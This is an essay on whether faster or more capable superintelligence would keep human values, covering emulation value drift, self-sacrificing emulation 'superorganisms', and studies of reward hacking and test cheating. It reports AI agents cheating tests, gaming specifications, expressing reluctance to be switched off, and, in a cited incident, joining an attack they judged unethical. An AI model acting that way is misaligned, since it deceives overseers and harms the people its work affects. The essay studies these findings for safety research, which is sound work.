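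AI Impacts discusses a related argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who think intelligence matters less for long-term goals, where even the best planners have to rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts agrees only in part. Good rules of thumb are themselves hard to find, and chief executives may score lower because firms also choose them for other qualities, such as charisma. The advantage of greater intelligence may be smaller than people expect, but the argument does not show that it is close to zero.

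Intelligence also cannot replace laboratories and factories, as Kelly argued and as *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) argues at greater length. But a better mind might find a plan that needed fewer of them. A commenter on that essay cites Yudkowsky's scenario of a machine that learns to design proteins, emails a DNA sequence to a commercial laboratory and receives proteins in the post that assemble themselves into tiny machines. The essay's writer replied that a few days' post would bring far too little protein for a war against governments. The commenter answered that machines that copied themselves could multiply from almost nothing. Another commenter doubted that the machines would survive among the microbes already living everywhere. None of them could settle whether this plan, which a person had devised, would work.

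Vinding uses chess to suggest that people may already be close to the ceiling in some areas. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, a beginner starts at around 300 and Magnus Carlsen's record is 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would reach about 3,600, so the best human player is much closer to perfection than to a beginner. He admits that chess is only one limited game. But a rating gap of 700 means that the weaker player can expect to score less than 2% of the available points, and a lead of that size would be enough for a superintelligence to win a competition with people for control.

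## Would a faster mind keep human values where a better mind would lose them?

How much a lead in ability matters depends on what the leading mind wants, and a faster mind seems more likely than a better one to keep human values. The most obvious way to get a mind that thinks as people do, only faster, is to copy a person. A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Engineers would scan the brain, model how its cells behave and connect, and run the model, without needing to know how the brain produces a thought. On a fast enough computer, the model would be a speed superintelligence, and it would start with the person's loyalties and sense of right and wrong.

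No quality superintelligence exists to copy, so its makers would probably have to build one from scratch, and it would start with whatever values they managed to give it. If so, value inheritance, the passing of human values to an artificial mind, would happen automatically with the faster mind but is an unsolved problem for the better one. *Superintelligence 27*, the reading group's notes on a later chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, lists inherited values among three possible reasons to think emulations safer than other AI. Bostrom had doubts about all three. He was comparing emulations with AI in general, so applying the comparison to speed and quality is a further step.

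### One missing value

In January 2009, Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* that a nearly correct copy of human values might be almost worthless. He claimed that the future will contain hardly anything of value unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit the details of human morality.

His best example is boredom. A mind with almost all human values except the dislike of repetition would find the best experience available and replay it forever. Suppose this experience is worth 1 the first time, and for a person each repetition is worth half as much as the time before. Having it a million times is then worth just under 2 to the person, who would do better to try something new, but a million to the mind without boredom. Boredom is a kind of diminishing return, and a machine that ignored diminishing returns ruined the 99-unit world even though it overvalued clips by only 1%.

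Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not feel boredom. A mind that never tries anything new will miss better options, but in his view an efficient maximiser would explore just enough to find a good option and then stick to it. He thinks the human wish for a steady trickle of novelty, for its own sake, is an accident of evolution.

In another example, a mind keeps the feelings that people enjoy but loses the idea that they should be about something real. It feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them, though he says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

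Some people would happily leave the future to strange beings with strange goals. Yudkowsky says he would also welcome a galaxy full of them, but that wanting a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, and a paperclip maximiser doesn't have it.

He claims only that there is more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, not that every omission would be. He also says that a full defence would draw on three-quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, so the essay mostly states his conclusion. His examples involve values that are missing altogether, whereas in the 99-unit world, a machine that gave clips twice their proper weight did people little harm.

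An emulation seems well protected against this kind of loss, because engineers who copy a brain also copy whatever makes its owner bored, even if nobody thinks to list boredom. But if the fragility argument is right and small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, it matters a great deal whose brain they copy. People disagree about what makes a future good, so an emulation of one person, with enough power, could ruin it for everyone who disagrees with that person.

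### Gaps in the copy

Bostrom pointed out that an emulation might have to copy the brain more faithfully to inherit human values than to do useful work. A firm that bought an emulated accountant would notice at once if it couldn't add up, but might take years to notice that it no longer minded hurting people.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains how such gaps could arise. Brain cells change over minutes, hours and days as a person learns, and these slow changes are very hard to measure. Engineers would be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning, training the missing parts until the whole model worked well. The result might behave just like the original person for 30 seconds, then slowly diverge as it learned from experience in a way that no person does. Training a model to be useful is much easier than training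 it to be human or good, so each gap engineers fill this way would probably make the model more capable without making it much more like the original person.

The writer objects to the research into emulations, not to emulations themselves. A faithful emulation would be "aligned or mostly-aligned AGI [artificial general intelligence], in a sense", and its risks would probably be worth taking, given the danger from other AI. But a project that got between 5% and 95% of the way there would probably give AI developers powerful pieces of a brain without the person they came from. The essay is weaker on which pieces a person's decency depends on. The writer calls the examples fanciful and says real cases of people with unusual brains would have been better.

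Making an emulation run faster makes it harder to copy a person faithfully. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, apparently the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, notes that simulating a chip transistor by transistor is extremely slow. Even the fastest computer could not run Pong, a video game from 1972, at its proper speed that way. Programs that run old games at full speed can do so because somebody understood what the chip was doing and left out the rest. An emulation 1,000 times faster than a brain would probably need shortcuts too, and for each one somebody would have to decide which details of a person don't matter.

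Engineers could test a copy by comparing it with the person whose brain was scanned, but that person can't speed up. To compare how the two change over ten years of experience, the engineers would have to wait ten years for the person. If the scan destroyed the brain, as early scans might, they would have nobody to compare the copy with.

### Ten thousand years in ten

Even a perfect copy of a human mind would be subject to value drift, the gradual change in what a mind wants as it learns, ages or is altered. An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human brain would live through 10,000 years, about twice the length of recorded history, while the people who approved of its original values aged ten years.

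Suppose a mind has a one in 1,000 chance, in each year of thought, of giving up a value it once considered essential. A person would have a 99% chance of keeping that value for ten years. The emulation would have about a one in 22,000 chance of keeping it over the same ten calendar years. To have a 90% chance, it would need to cut the risk per year of thought to about one in 95,000.

That calculation assumes that lost values never return. If values instead change at random in either direction, their typical distance from where they began grows with the square root of time. After 10,000 years the emulation would be about 32 times as far from its original values as after ten years, not 1,000 times. It might stay closer still if something kept pulling it back, such as daily contact with ordinary people. But it would experience almost three years for each day of its friends' lives, so it may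 not keep in touch with them.

Bostrom's argument that a machine would protect its goal gives little reason to expect a faster human mind to keep its values, because people may have no single top goal to protect. An emulation of a kind person might lose its kindness over 10,000 years, even though a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal for that long.

Vinge doubted that a long-lived mind could stay both sane and itself. It would have to grow to avoid becoming the tape loop he described. Once it had grown great enough and looked back, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" It would still contain everything it had once been, but also vastly more. If he is right, a speed superintelligence that lasts long enough must either become a repeating loop or turn into a quality superintelligence. If it then feels little for its earlier self, it may feel even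 less for the people it knew at that time.

Vinge posed this as a question and had no evidence for an answer, since nobody has lived for even 200 years. Many adults feel great tenderness for the children they once were, even after growing a good deal, but they have grown much less than Vinge had in mind.

Drift in values is not always a loss. Few people today would want their great-grandparents' opinions fixed for ever. In his comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes compares advanced AI to the next generation of people. Parents try to give their children a good character, and they don't think they have failed just because they can't control what their descendants will decide. He thinks an AI with a good character should count as a success by the same standard. The essay's greater concern is reflective stability, which is whether a mind's values would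 survive if it examined and rewrote itself.

Byrnes's comparison is a reason to tolerate some change, but human generations replace one another slowly and have similar brains. In ten calendar years, the emulation would go through as much time as about 400 human generations. It could also rewrite parts of its mind that children can't change in their own.

### Which copies would survive

Competition among emulations can change the population's values even if no individual emulation's values change. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) concluded that if anyone could copy and delete emulations freely, competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to die for the group's aims.

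The advantage comes from avoiding tiredness and boredom. An employer could save an emulation when it was most rested and alert, run a fresh copy from that moment for each short task, and then delete the copy to make room for the next. Shulman estimated that this might multiply output several times over. An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape, while a member of a superorganism would accept deletion.

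Many people might already be willing to be deleted and replaced. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might regard deletion and replacement as no worse than forgetting an evening.

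A small advantage would be enough for such a group to take over. If a self-sacrificing lineage starts with 1% of all emulations and grows by 10% more than the rest in each round of competition, it will make up over 99% of the population after 100 rounds, even if no emulation changes its values. Shulman expected wages to fall until they barely covered the cost of running an emulation, so those that fell behind would not earn enough to keep running.

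Employers could also experiment by teaching a million copies in different ways, or by altering their software to imitate the effects of drugs or surgery, and then use the best performers as the template for the next generation. Most alterations would cause damage, but a few might raise output. If some of those also changed the emulation's values, competition could force everybody to adopt the alterations anyway. Shulman warned that this might eventually produce a population that earlier people and emulations would have considered worthless.

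Copying also offers a remedy for value drift. A superorganism can test a saved emulation thoroughly, make any number of copies, and delete each one before its values have time to change. At 1,000 times human speed, a copy that works a forty-hour week lasts 2.4 minutes of outside time. But a copy deleted that early doesn't learn much. Shulman allows new saved versions that include what a copy has learned, but each new version is another chance for values to drift.

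Whether stable values are good depends on which values were saved. According to Shulman, billions of identical, loyal officials could enforce a liberal constitution, police a treaty between rival states or maintain a permanent totalitarian government. They might also be more willing to fight. In his example, a surprise attack would destroy the enemy but provoke retaliation that killed 90% of the attacker's population. People who cared about their own lives would be horrified, but a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies. He recommended choosing, testing and bringing up the earliest emulations very carefully.

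Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* imagines a society of emulations, answered Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He described the paper as another argument for the belief that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. Like Shulman, Hanson expects emulations to form groups of copies, but in *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* he describes individuals who still work hard to show their own identities and abilities, and their loyalty to a team. He thinks their lives might differ from ours as much as ours do from those of farmers. Even so, they would be more recognisably human than Shulman's emulations.

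### Human nature as a template

A perfect copy of a human being would also have human faults. Bostrom thought it unclear whether human nature was a desirable template, since people are often not very nice. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 27*, one reader suggested elephants as a model, saying that they are very intelligent and neither hunt nor make war, but another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

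Vinge went further and suggested that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one copied from a human. He thought millions of years of evolution had taught people to treat competition as deadly, even where the losers can now join the winners. A new mind would not carry this history, so it might be much more benign than one "based on fang and talon". This reverses the argument for emulation, because a sped-up human mind would inherit human cruelty and ambition too. Vinge presented this only as a possibility, and a mind built from scratch might lack human sympathy as well as cruelty.

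People's good behaviour depends partly on other people, who can refuse to cooperate, vote them out or put them in prison. A very fast emulation that could copy itself might be free of all those restraints. In Hanson's *The Age of Em*, emulations dominate the economy, some biological people live at the margins on income from their investments, and the rest die out. Scientific American's review of the book, *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, argues that this is too optimistic, because minds that clever should find a way to take the investments too. The review may be too confident, since rich people today could often rob poorer ones and mostly don't, although rich people have to answer to courts and emulations might not.

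*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) argues that law and security would matter as much as character. It concludes that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their rights over computing time, but more likely to destabilise international politics if thieves could easily take it. A stolen computer can run a stolen copy, so poor security would let one faction multiply and leave everyone else worse off. The Hugging Face incident is a reason to worry that computing time would not be secure enough.

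Eckersley and Sandberg also thought emulation would be safer if it came early, while computers were slower, because its effects would then be more gradual. More tentatively, they suggested that scanning brains before neuroscience fully understood them might help, because more emulations would then exist at the start. In their analysis, the danger comes largely from the emulations' speed and numbers, and having human values doesn't remove it.

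### A second transition

After emulations exist, people or the emulations themselves could still build other kinds of AI, a step Bostrom calls a second transition. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon described emulation as an unstable resting point that might still help people build safe AI.

Developing emulations first might go better than jumping directly to AI. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so a new machine would have a smaller lead over them than over people. Something whose mind differs less from your own is probably easier to control. The first group to develop emulations might also be far enough ahead of its rivals to work on AI without rushing.

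But making emulations first would add their risk to that of the later AI. If building AI directly carried a 30% risk of catastrophe and emulations carried a 10% risk, making emulations first would be safer only if it reduced the risk from the later AI to below about 22%. Bostrom judged that emulation would probably lower the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk was unclear. He also feared that research on emulation would lead instead to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person.

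### Two separate questions

Neuromorphic AI shows why it is too simple to pair faster minds with keeping human values and better minds with losing them. How a mind surpasses people is a separate question from where its values come from, and either kind of superintelligence could get its values from any of three sources.

| Source of values | Speed superintelligence | Quality superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
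| Copied from a brain | A brain emulation on fast hardware | An emulation with improvements that let it think far better than any person |
| Learned from human text | A language model of human ability on very fast chips | A language model that reasons far better than people |
| Given as a written objective | A planner of human ability that runs very fast and wants only paperclips | Bostrom's paperclip maximiser |

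The argument at the start of this section compares the top left of the table with the bottom right. The bottom left describes a faster machine that thinks no better than its programmers but has nothing in common with them, and it could use its extra time to make more paperclips. The top right describes a better mind that begins with a particular person's values.

The way the mind is built links the two questions. Copying a brain reproduces both human abilities and human values, which is why the top left seems so natural. Moving from there to the top right requires altering the brain, which also holds the values. Shulman's experiments on copies suggest that anyone who selects alterations for their effect on performance may change the values without noticing. A careful emulation could make small changes and check itself after each one, but it would be checking with the mind it had just changed.

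Whether the values could survive such changes depends partly on where they are in the brain. If they are mixed in with everything else, any improvement in thinking could disturb them. If they are largely separate, engineers could improve the rest of the brain, but they could also copy the rest and leave the values out.

### A brain without the kindness

Byrnes argues that the brain is divided in roughly this way, and Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the two systems he proposes. The learning subsystem starts out knowing little and learns from experience, like an artificial neural network. The steering subsystem, which is mostly hardwired, sets the goals and sends the reward signals that shape the learning.

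Byrnes expects future developers to copy the brain's learning system but not its steering subsystem. He thinks the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs one large and fairly uniform learning method, so whoever works out a small piece of it may have most of the answer. According to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a company called Flourish already has $500 million in funding, and one of its neuroscientists hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm". In comments on LessWrong, Byrnes describes the steering subsystem as a tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as keeping track of loneliness. Scientists carefully describe about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 would take 300 years at that rate. Not all would matter for kindness, and Byrnes hopes that detailed maps of the brain's wiring would show which ones to study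 first.

A machine with only the learning half would get its goals from a reward function that programmers would have to write. That puts it in the bottom row of the table, however much its thinking resembles ours. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines that a research team already has such a machine and asks him what code to write. He calls the default result a "ruthless sociopath AI", which pursues its reward, or something close to it, with no concern for people's welfare or for any rules. He proposes working out how human social drives operate and giving the machine something similar.

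On this view, a good upbringing wouldn't be enough to make a machine kind. A child in a loving family learns kindness partly because they already enjoy affection and approval. A machine without those drives, raised in the same home, would learn what its family wanted to hear and use that knowledge to pursue whatever its reward function favoured.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes says that without some conceptual breakthrough, future AI will not be even "slightly nice". He made the same argument again in February 2026, in a post called *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). His case depends on a theory of the brain and on a kind of AI that nobody has built. It also assumes that developers are bad at writing reward functions, since a good enough one would solve the problem without neuroscience. That assumption is fairly plausible, given the history of reward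 hacking.

If his division of the brain is correct, it counts against the idea that a faster mind would keep human values and a better one would lose them. A mind could think as people do, but faster, and have none of their kindness. A mind could also have a much better learning system than ours and keep drives like ours, though it might form concepts those drives had never encountered. Human sympathy responds to faces, voices and suffering, and it is hard to say how it would respond to a plan that only the machine could understand.

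### What language models inherit

Today's language models belong in the middle row of the table, although none of them is a superintelligence of either kind. They learned most of what they know about human values by imitating human writing. They are not copies of a brain, and they have no single written goal.

Byrnes thinks this imitation does have an effect. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he uses the term Approval Reward for a drive that makes people want to be liked and admired. He argues that nearly everyone has it, perhaps apart from some sociopaths, and that it explains why many people find it hard to imagine a ruthless AI. Language models behave in similar ways, which doesn't surprise him because imitating humans has shaped them so much. He therefore expects much more trouble from brain-like AI than from models like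 today's.

Imitation is also a flawed way to inherit values. Human writing contains the thoughts of swindlers and tyrants as well as nurses, and a model that predicts text has to learn them all. Developers then train the model further to bring out the character they want. If they use reinforcement learning, the reward is a proxy objective, so the more it shapes the model's behaviour, the closer the model moves to the bottom row.

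The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence of both influences. The agents judged the attack unethical, presumably because of what they had learned from human text, but they joined in anyway, after training that had sometimes rewarded cheating. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened a habit of cheating in these models, and their knowledge of human morality was not enough to stop them.

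The agents' most humanlike trait, their willingness to take risks for one another, is harder to trace. It looks like sympathy learned from people, but it may be another result of reward, since OpenAI trains its models to cooperate.

OpenAI's finding that standing instructions and software can greatly reduce break-ins isn't clear evidence of good values either, because a model can obey an instruction not to break in without respecting other people's property. But to obey at all, the model must have learned what staying within bounds means, and it probably learned much of that from human text.

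Comparing different models can't show how much each kind of training contributes, because the models differ in other ways too. A cleaner experiment would save a copy of one model, train the original further with reinforcement learning, and give both versions the same opportunities to cheat. Researchers would have to look at what the two versions did as well as what they said, because both could probably answer written ethics questions correctly.

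## Does misbehaviour grow with more thinking time or with a better model?

Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence yet, but researchers can roughly imitate a faster one by letting a current language model reason for longer before it answers, and a better one by replacing that model with a more capable one. Longer reasoning resembles speed because a faster mind can take more steps of thought before a deadline.

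Thinking time and model quality are both flawed stand-ins for a superintelligence's speed and quality. A model may use extra time badly in a way that a sped-up person would not. The extra time tested is also short. Several studies stop at around 16,000 tokens of reasoning, which takes just over five minutes at 50 tokens a second. The tests also seldom include overseers too slow to keep up with a fast mind, although outpacing overseers is much of what would make speed dangerous.

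A more capable model usually also differs from a weaker one in its training data, its later training and how hard its developers worked to stop it cheating. Comparing different sizes within one family of models removes some of these differences, but most such studies cover only a few sizes. No model in these studies is known to have ideas that people could never follow.

### Longer reasoning

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models perform worse. In one task, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant remarks about probability, and must say how many fruits you have. The answer to every question of this type is two. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of them right with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90% when it reasoned at length.

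In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, but Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress when it reasoned for longer. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

These mistakes aren't misbehaviour, but Gema and colleagues also asked models safety questions, including some about how they feel about being switched off. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. For OpenAI's o3 the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed at about 71 or 72%. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend for any model. Sonnet 4 often doubted whether the preference it expressed was real, and what a model writes about an imaginary shutdown is weak evidence of what it would do in a real one.

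Earlier researchers had collected tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. When Gema and colleagues gave models more thinking time on those tasks, performance hardly fell. More thinking time and greater size therefore seem to cause different failures, which is a reason to study them separately.

Extra thinking time can also stop helping. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two models on 60 problems from a mathematics competition, with limits of up to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. A fast mind with the same problem would be less capable than its speed suggests, and probably less dangerous.

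### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A paperclip maximiser goes wrong in the same direction every time, because it has a goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the errors of current models look like that or are more like accidents. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance.

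Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that alternates between 102 and 108 has an average of 105, so its squared bias is 25, its variance is 9 and its error is 34. Its error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, is 26%. A better model alternates between 98 and 104. Its variance is still 9, but its squared bias is only 1, so its error is 10 and its error-incoherence is 90%.

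Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and safety questions. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This is partly because hard questions take longer, but the pattern also appeared when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question.

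When the researchers instructed models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Such an instruction is a better stand-in for speed than an attempt that runs long without one, because a faster mind has more time on every question, including those it finds easy. An uninstructed attempt may run long because the model was already confused, so it is weaker evidence that a faster mind would be muddled.

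Averaging several answers to a question also reduced the variance, roughly in proportion to the number of answers. A fast mind could do this itself by working through a problem 32 times before answering, but it could not average actions that it can't take back.

Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias (consistent error) fell much faster than their variance (inconsistent error).

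Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI may cause industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal. This counts against the paperclip story only where the goal is right. They believe the objectives in their tasks were sound, but worry that a badly specified objective would account for most of the error as models improve. A paperclip maximiser has a badly specified objective, so their results don't rule it out.

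### Pushing harder on a flawed objective

Two studies from 2022 did use flawed objectives. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so one large reward model stood in for people, and its scores were treated as the true scores. Smaller reward models learned from its choices and served as proxies.

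The researchers then had a language model write n answers to a prompt and kept the one with the highest proxy score. This is a closer stand-in for speed than long reasoning, since a mind that thinks faster gets through more attempts before a deadline. The true score followed the formula

true score = d × (α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The distance d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write, and d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

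With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the true score peaks when the model writes about 150 answers. At 60,000 answers the score has lost a third of its gain, and at about 24 million it has returned to its starting value. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 answers, and the formula they had chosen after seeing results for up to 1,000 still fit.

They also briefly compared two sizes of the model that writes the answers, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The larger model wrote better answers before selection and gained less from it. But the true score peaked at almost the same distance for both models, and the gap between the proxy and true scores was nearly the same. So in this experiment, more attempts eventually lowered the true score, and using a better model did not make this noticeably worse. However, two sizes are too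 few to establish a general rule, and neither model was trying to find flaws in the proxy.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of feedback behind the proxy. With up to 300,000 comparisons between answers, they found that the gain in true score grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

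where M is the number of comparisons and K is the amount of optimisation, equal to d² in the earlier formula. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Since K grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts, a mind that makes ten times as many attempts needs roughly ten times as much feedback to benefit from them. If the feedback comes from people, it will not speed up when the machine does.

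In the other 2022 study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents to act in four simulations, covering traffic, a pandemic, a diabetic patient's blood sugar and a video game. They used nine flawed rewards in all. As they enlarged the agents' networks, by between a hundred and ten thousand times, the true result got worse with five of the nine rewards, and with four of those five it got worse suddenly.

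In one case the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks let the car merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped it on the slip road. This raised the average because the many cars on the motorway kept their speed, but the stopped car made no progress. The smaller agents' driving gave no warning of this. It is a small example of the thresholds that Yudkowsky and Soares expect in AI.

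Pan and colleagues also found harm from longer training and from finer control of the car. But four of the nine rewards caused no such harm. In the video game, for example, they rewarded a pilot for surviving without shooting, and more capable agents generally flew better and earned more of the points the researchers cared about. Like the boat in CoastRunners, though, these agents had no knowledge of what people wanted.

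### Do stronger models cheat more?

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass the tests only by cheating. GPT-5, the strongest model they tried, passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks based on real software repairs, but only 2.9% of a similar set based on short programming puzzles.

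More capable models generally cheated more on the software repairs, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. Giving models several attempts with feedback, which is a little like giving them more time, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% and the honest success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%. The wording of the prompt mattered far more than capability or extra attempts. On another set of puzzles, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%.

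*SpecBench* (2026) suggests the opposite. It measures the gap between how well a model's program does on tests the model can see and on hidden tests of the same requirements. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though every model had one. *EvilGenie* (2025), another set of programming tasks, found no significant trend in cheating over time across all models, but among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less.

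These results differ partly because the benchmarks do. The tasks in *ImpossibleBench* can't be passed honestly, so a model can only pass more of them by cheating. *SpecBench* tasks have honest solutions, and a model that programs better is more likely to find them. A weak model may also write a program that passes only the visible tests because it can't write a better one, which is different from knowingly breaking a rule.

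*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives some support to this explanation. It tested 13 models on tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts, such as a file containing the answers. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. If cheating depends on how hard a task is for the model, a better model would cheat less on today's tasks, but people would presumably give it harder ones.

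A model can also seem honest because it can't cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hid the answer to a word game in a model's files, at six levels of difficulty. Two of the five models opened the file every time it was in plain sight and never when it was any harder to find. A more capable version of either model might cheat at the harder levels even if it were no more willing to cheat.

Comparisons within one family of models also disagree, although they should be clearer. In the coding tasks of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size, and was greater with 14 billion parameters than with 7 billion. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models and better-designed rewards each reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. A model with 32 billion parameters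 still hacked 11.9% of the time in the most favourable conditions.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such tests, declines to infer any general effect of scale from comparing different models' misbehaviour rates. That caution seems right, because so much depends on the task and the training.

### Varying both in one study

The most useful comparison of speed and quality comes from Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner's *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, a customer-service model could withhold a feedback link from angry customers. In another, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

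All six models cheated more overall with high reasoning effort, which gives them more thinking time, than with low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to less cheating. In the sales task, for example, the Claude models cheated less with more reasoning, while o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more. With no reasoning, the two Claude models cheated at least as much as with high effort. More reasoning can give a model time to find a way to cheat, but also time to decide against it.

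To vary the model, they compared four pairs in which developers had made the second model from the first, mainly by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model cheated more in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. (A 170% increase would raise a cheating rate of 10% to 27%.) The average increase was 301% in programming settings and 43% in other settings. This is close to comparing one model before and after further training. Thaman made a similar comparison with DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share the same original training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained mainly by reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3.

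A better model appears to be the greater worry, though better reasoning may not be the cause. Reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning, but it also rewards the model for passing tests, some of which it may have passed by cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not separate these two effects because they had no access to the developers' training records. They also note that some earlier models were too weak to reach the point in a task where cheating became possible.

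The comparison is also a limited test of thinking time. For the models whose limits the researchers set in tokens, high effort meant about six times as much reasoning as low effort. A weak effect over that range is little evidence of how a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would behave. The safest reading is that what a model's training rewarded has so far mattered more than how long it thinks, and that it is still unclear how much its ability matters.

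### From small models to large minds

A trend in today's models would be more useful if researchers could extend it. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring, for each kind of risk, how the effort needed to keep a model acceptably safe grows with its size N:

effort = a × Nᵏ

Safety effort grows more slowly than the model if k is below 1, and takes up a growing share of the work if k is above 1. Canale's first measurements used open models with up to 72 billion parameters.

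| Risk | k | Effort for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.9 times as much |
| Stated willingness to take risky actions | 0.48 | 3 times as much |
| Inputs designed to fool a text classifier | 0.60 | 4 times as much |
| Telling users what they want to hear | 0.89 | 8 times as much |

All four exponents are below 1, which is encouraging, although the last is too uncertain to classify. The first two rose towards 1 among the larger models. Canale makes no claim about the most advanced systems, and the results come from one author's early tests, which used one training method for each risk.

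Canale also proves that measurements on small models can be too optimistic. If the effort is a sum of several such terms, those with larger exponents overtake the others as size increases. For example, if the effort is really √N + N^1.5/1,000, it looks like a single law with an exponent of 0.52 between sizes 1 and 100. Extending that law to a size of 1,000,000 would underestimate the effort about 750-fold.

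Some effects reverse as models get larger. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested methods that train a model to give consistent answers. In models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, these methods reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs. At 70 billion they never reduced it, and on average it increased. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have given the wrong prediction for the larger ones, and both sizes are far below whatever a superintelligence would need.

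All these studies count only misbehaviour that people can recognise, and more data would not solve that problem for a quality superintelligence. Zhong and colleagues know that passing their test means cheating because they helped to create the contradiction in it. If a better mind cheated in a way that depended on a concept people lack, researchers would record an honest success, so its measured rate of cheating could fall even as its real rate rose.

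A mind that was only faster would be easier to test in this respect, but nobody has let a model think for the equivalent of a thousand years and then checked whether its goals had changed. Current models might not stay coherent long enough to make this worthwhile, but researchers could start with runs much longer than five minutes and test at intervals whether the model is willing to cheat.
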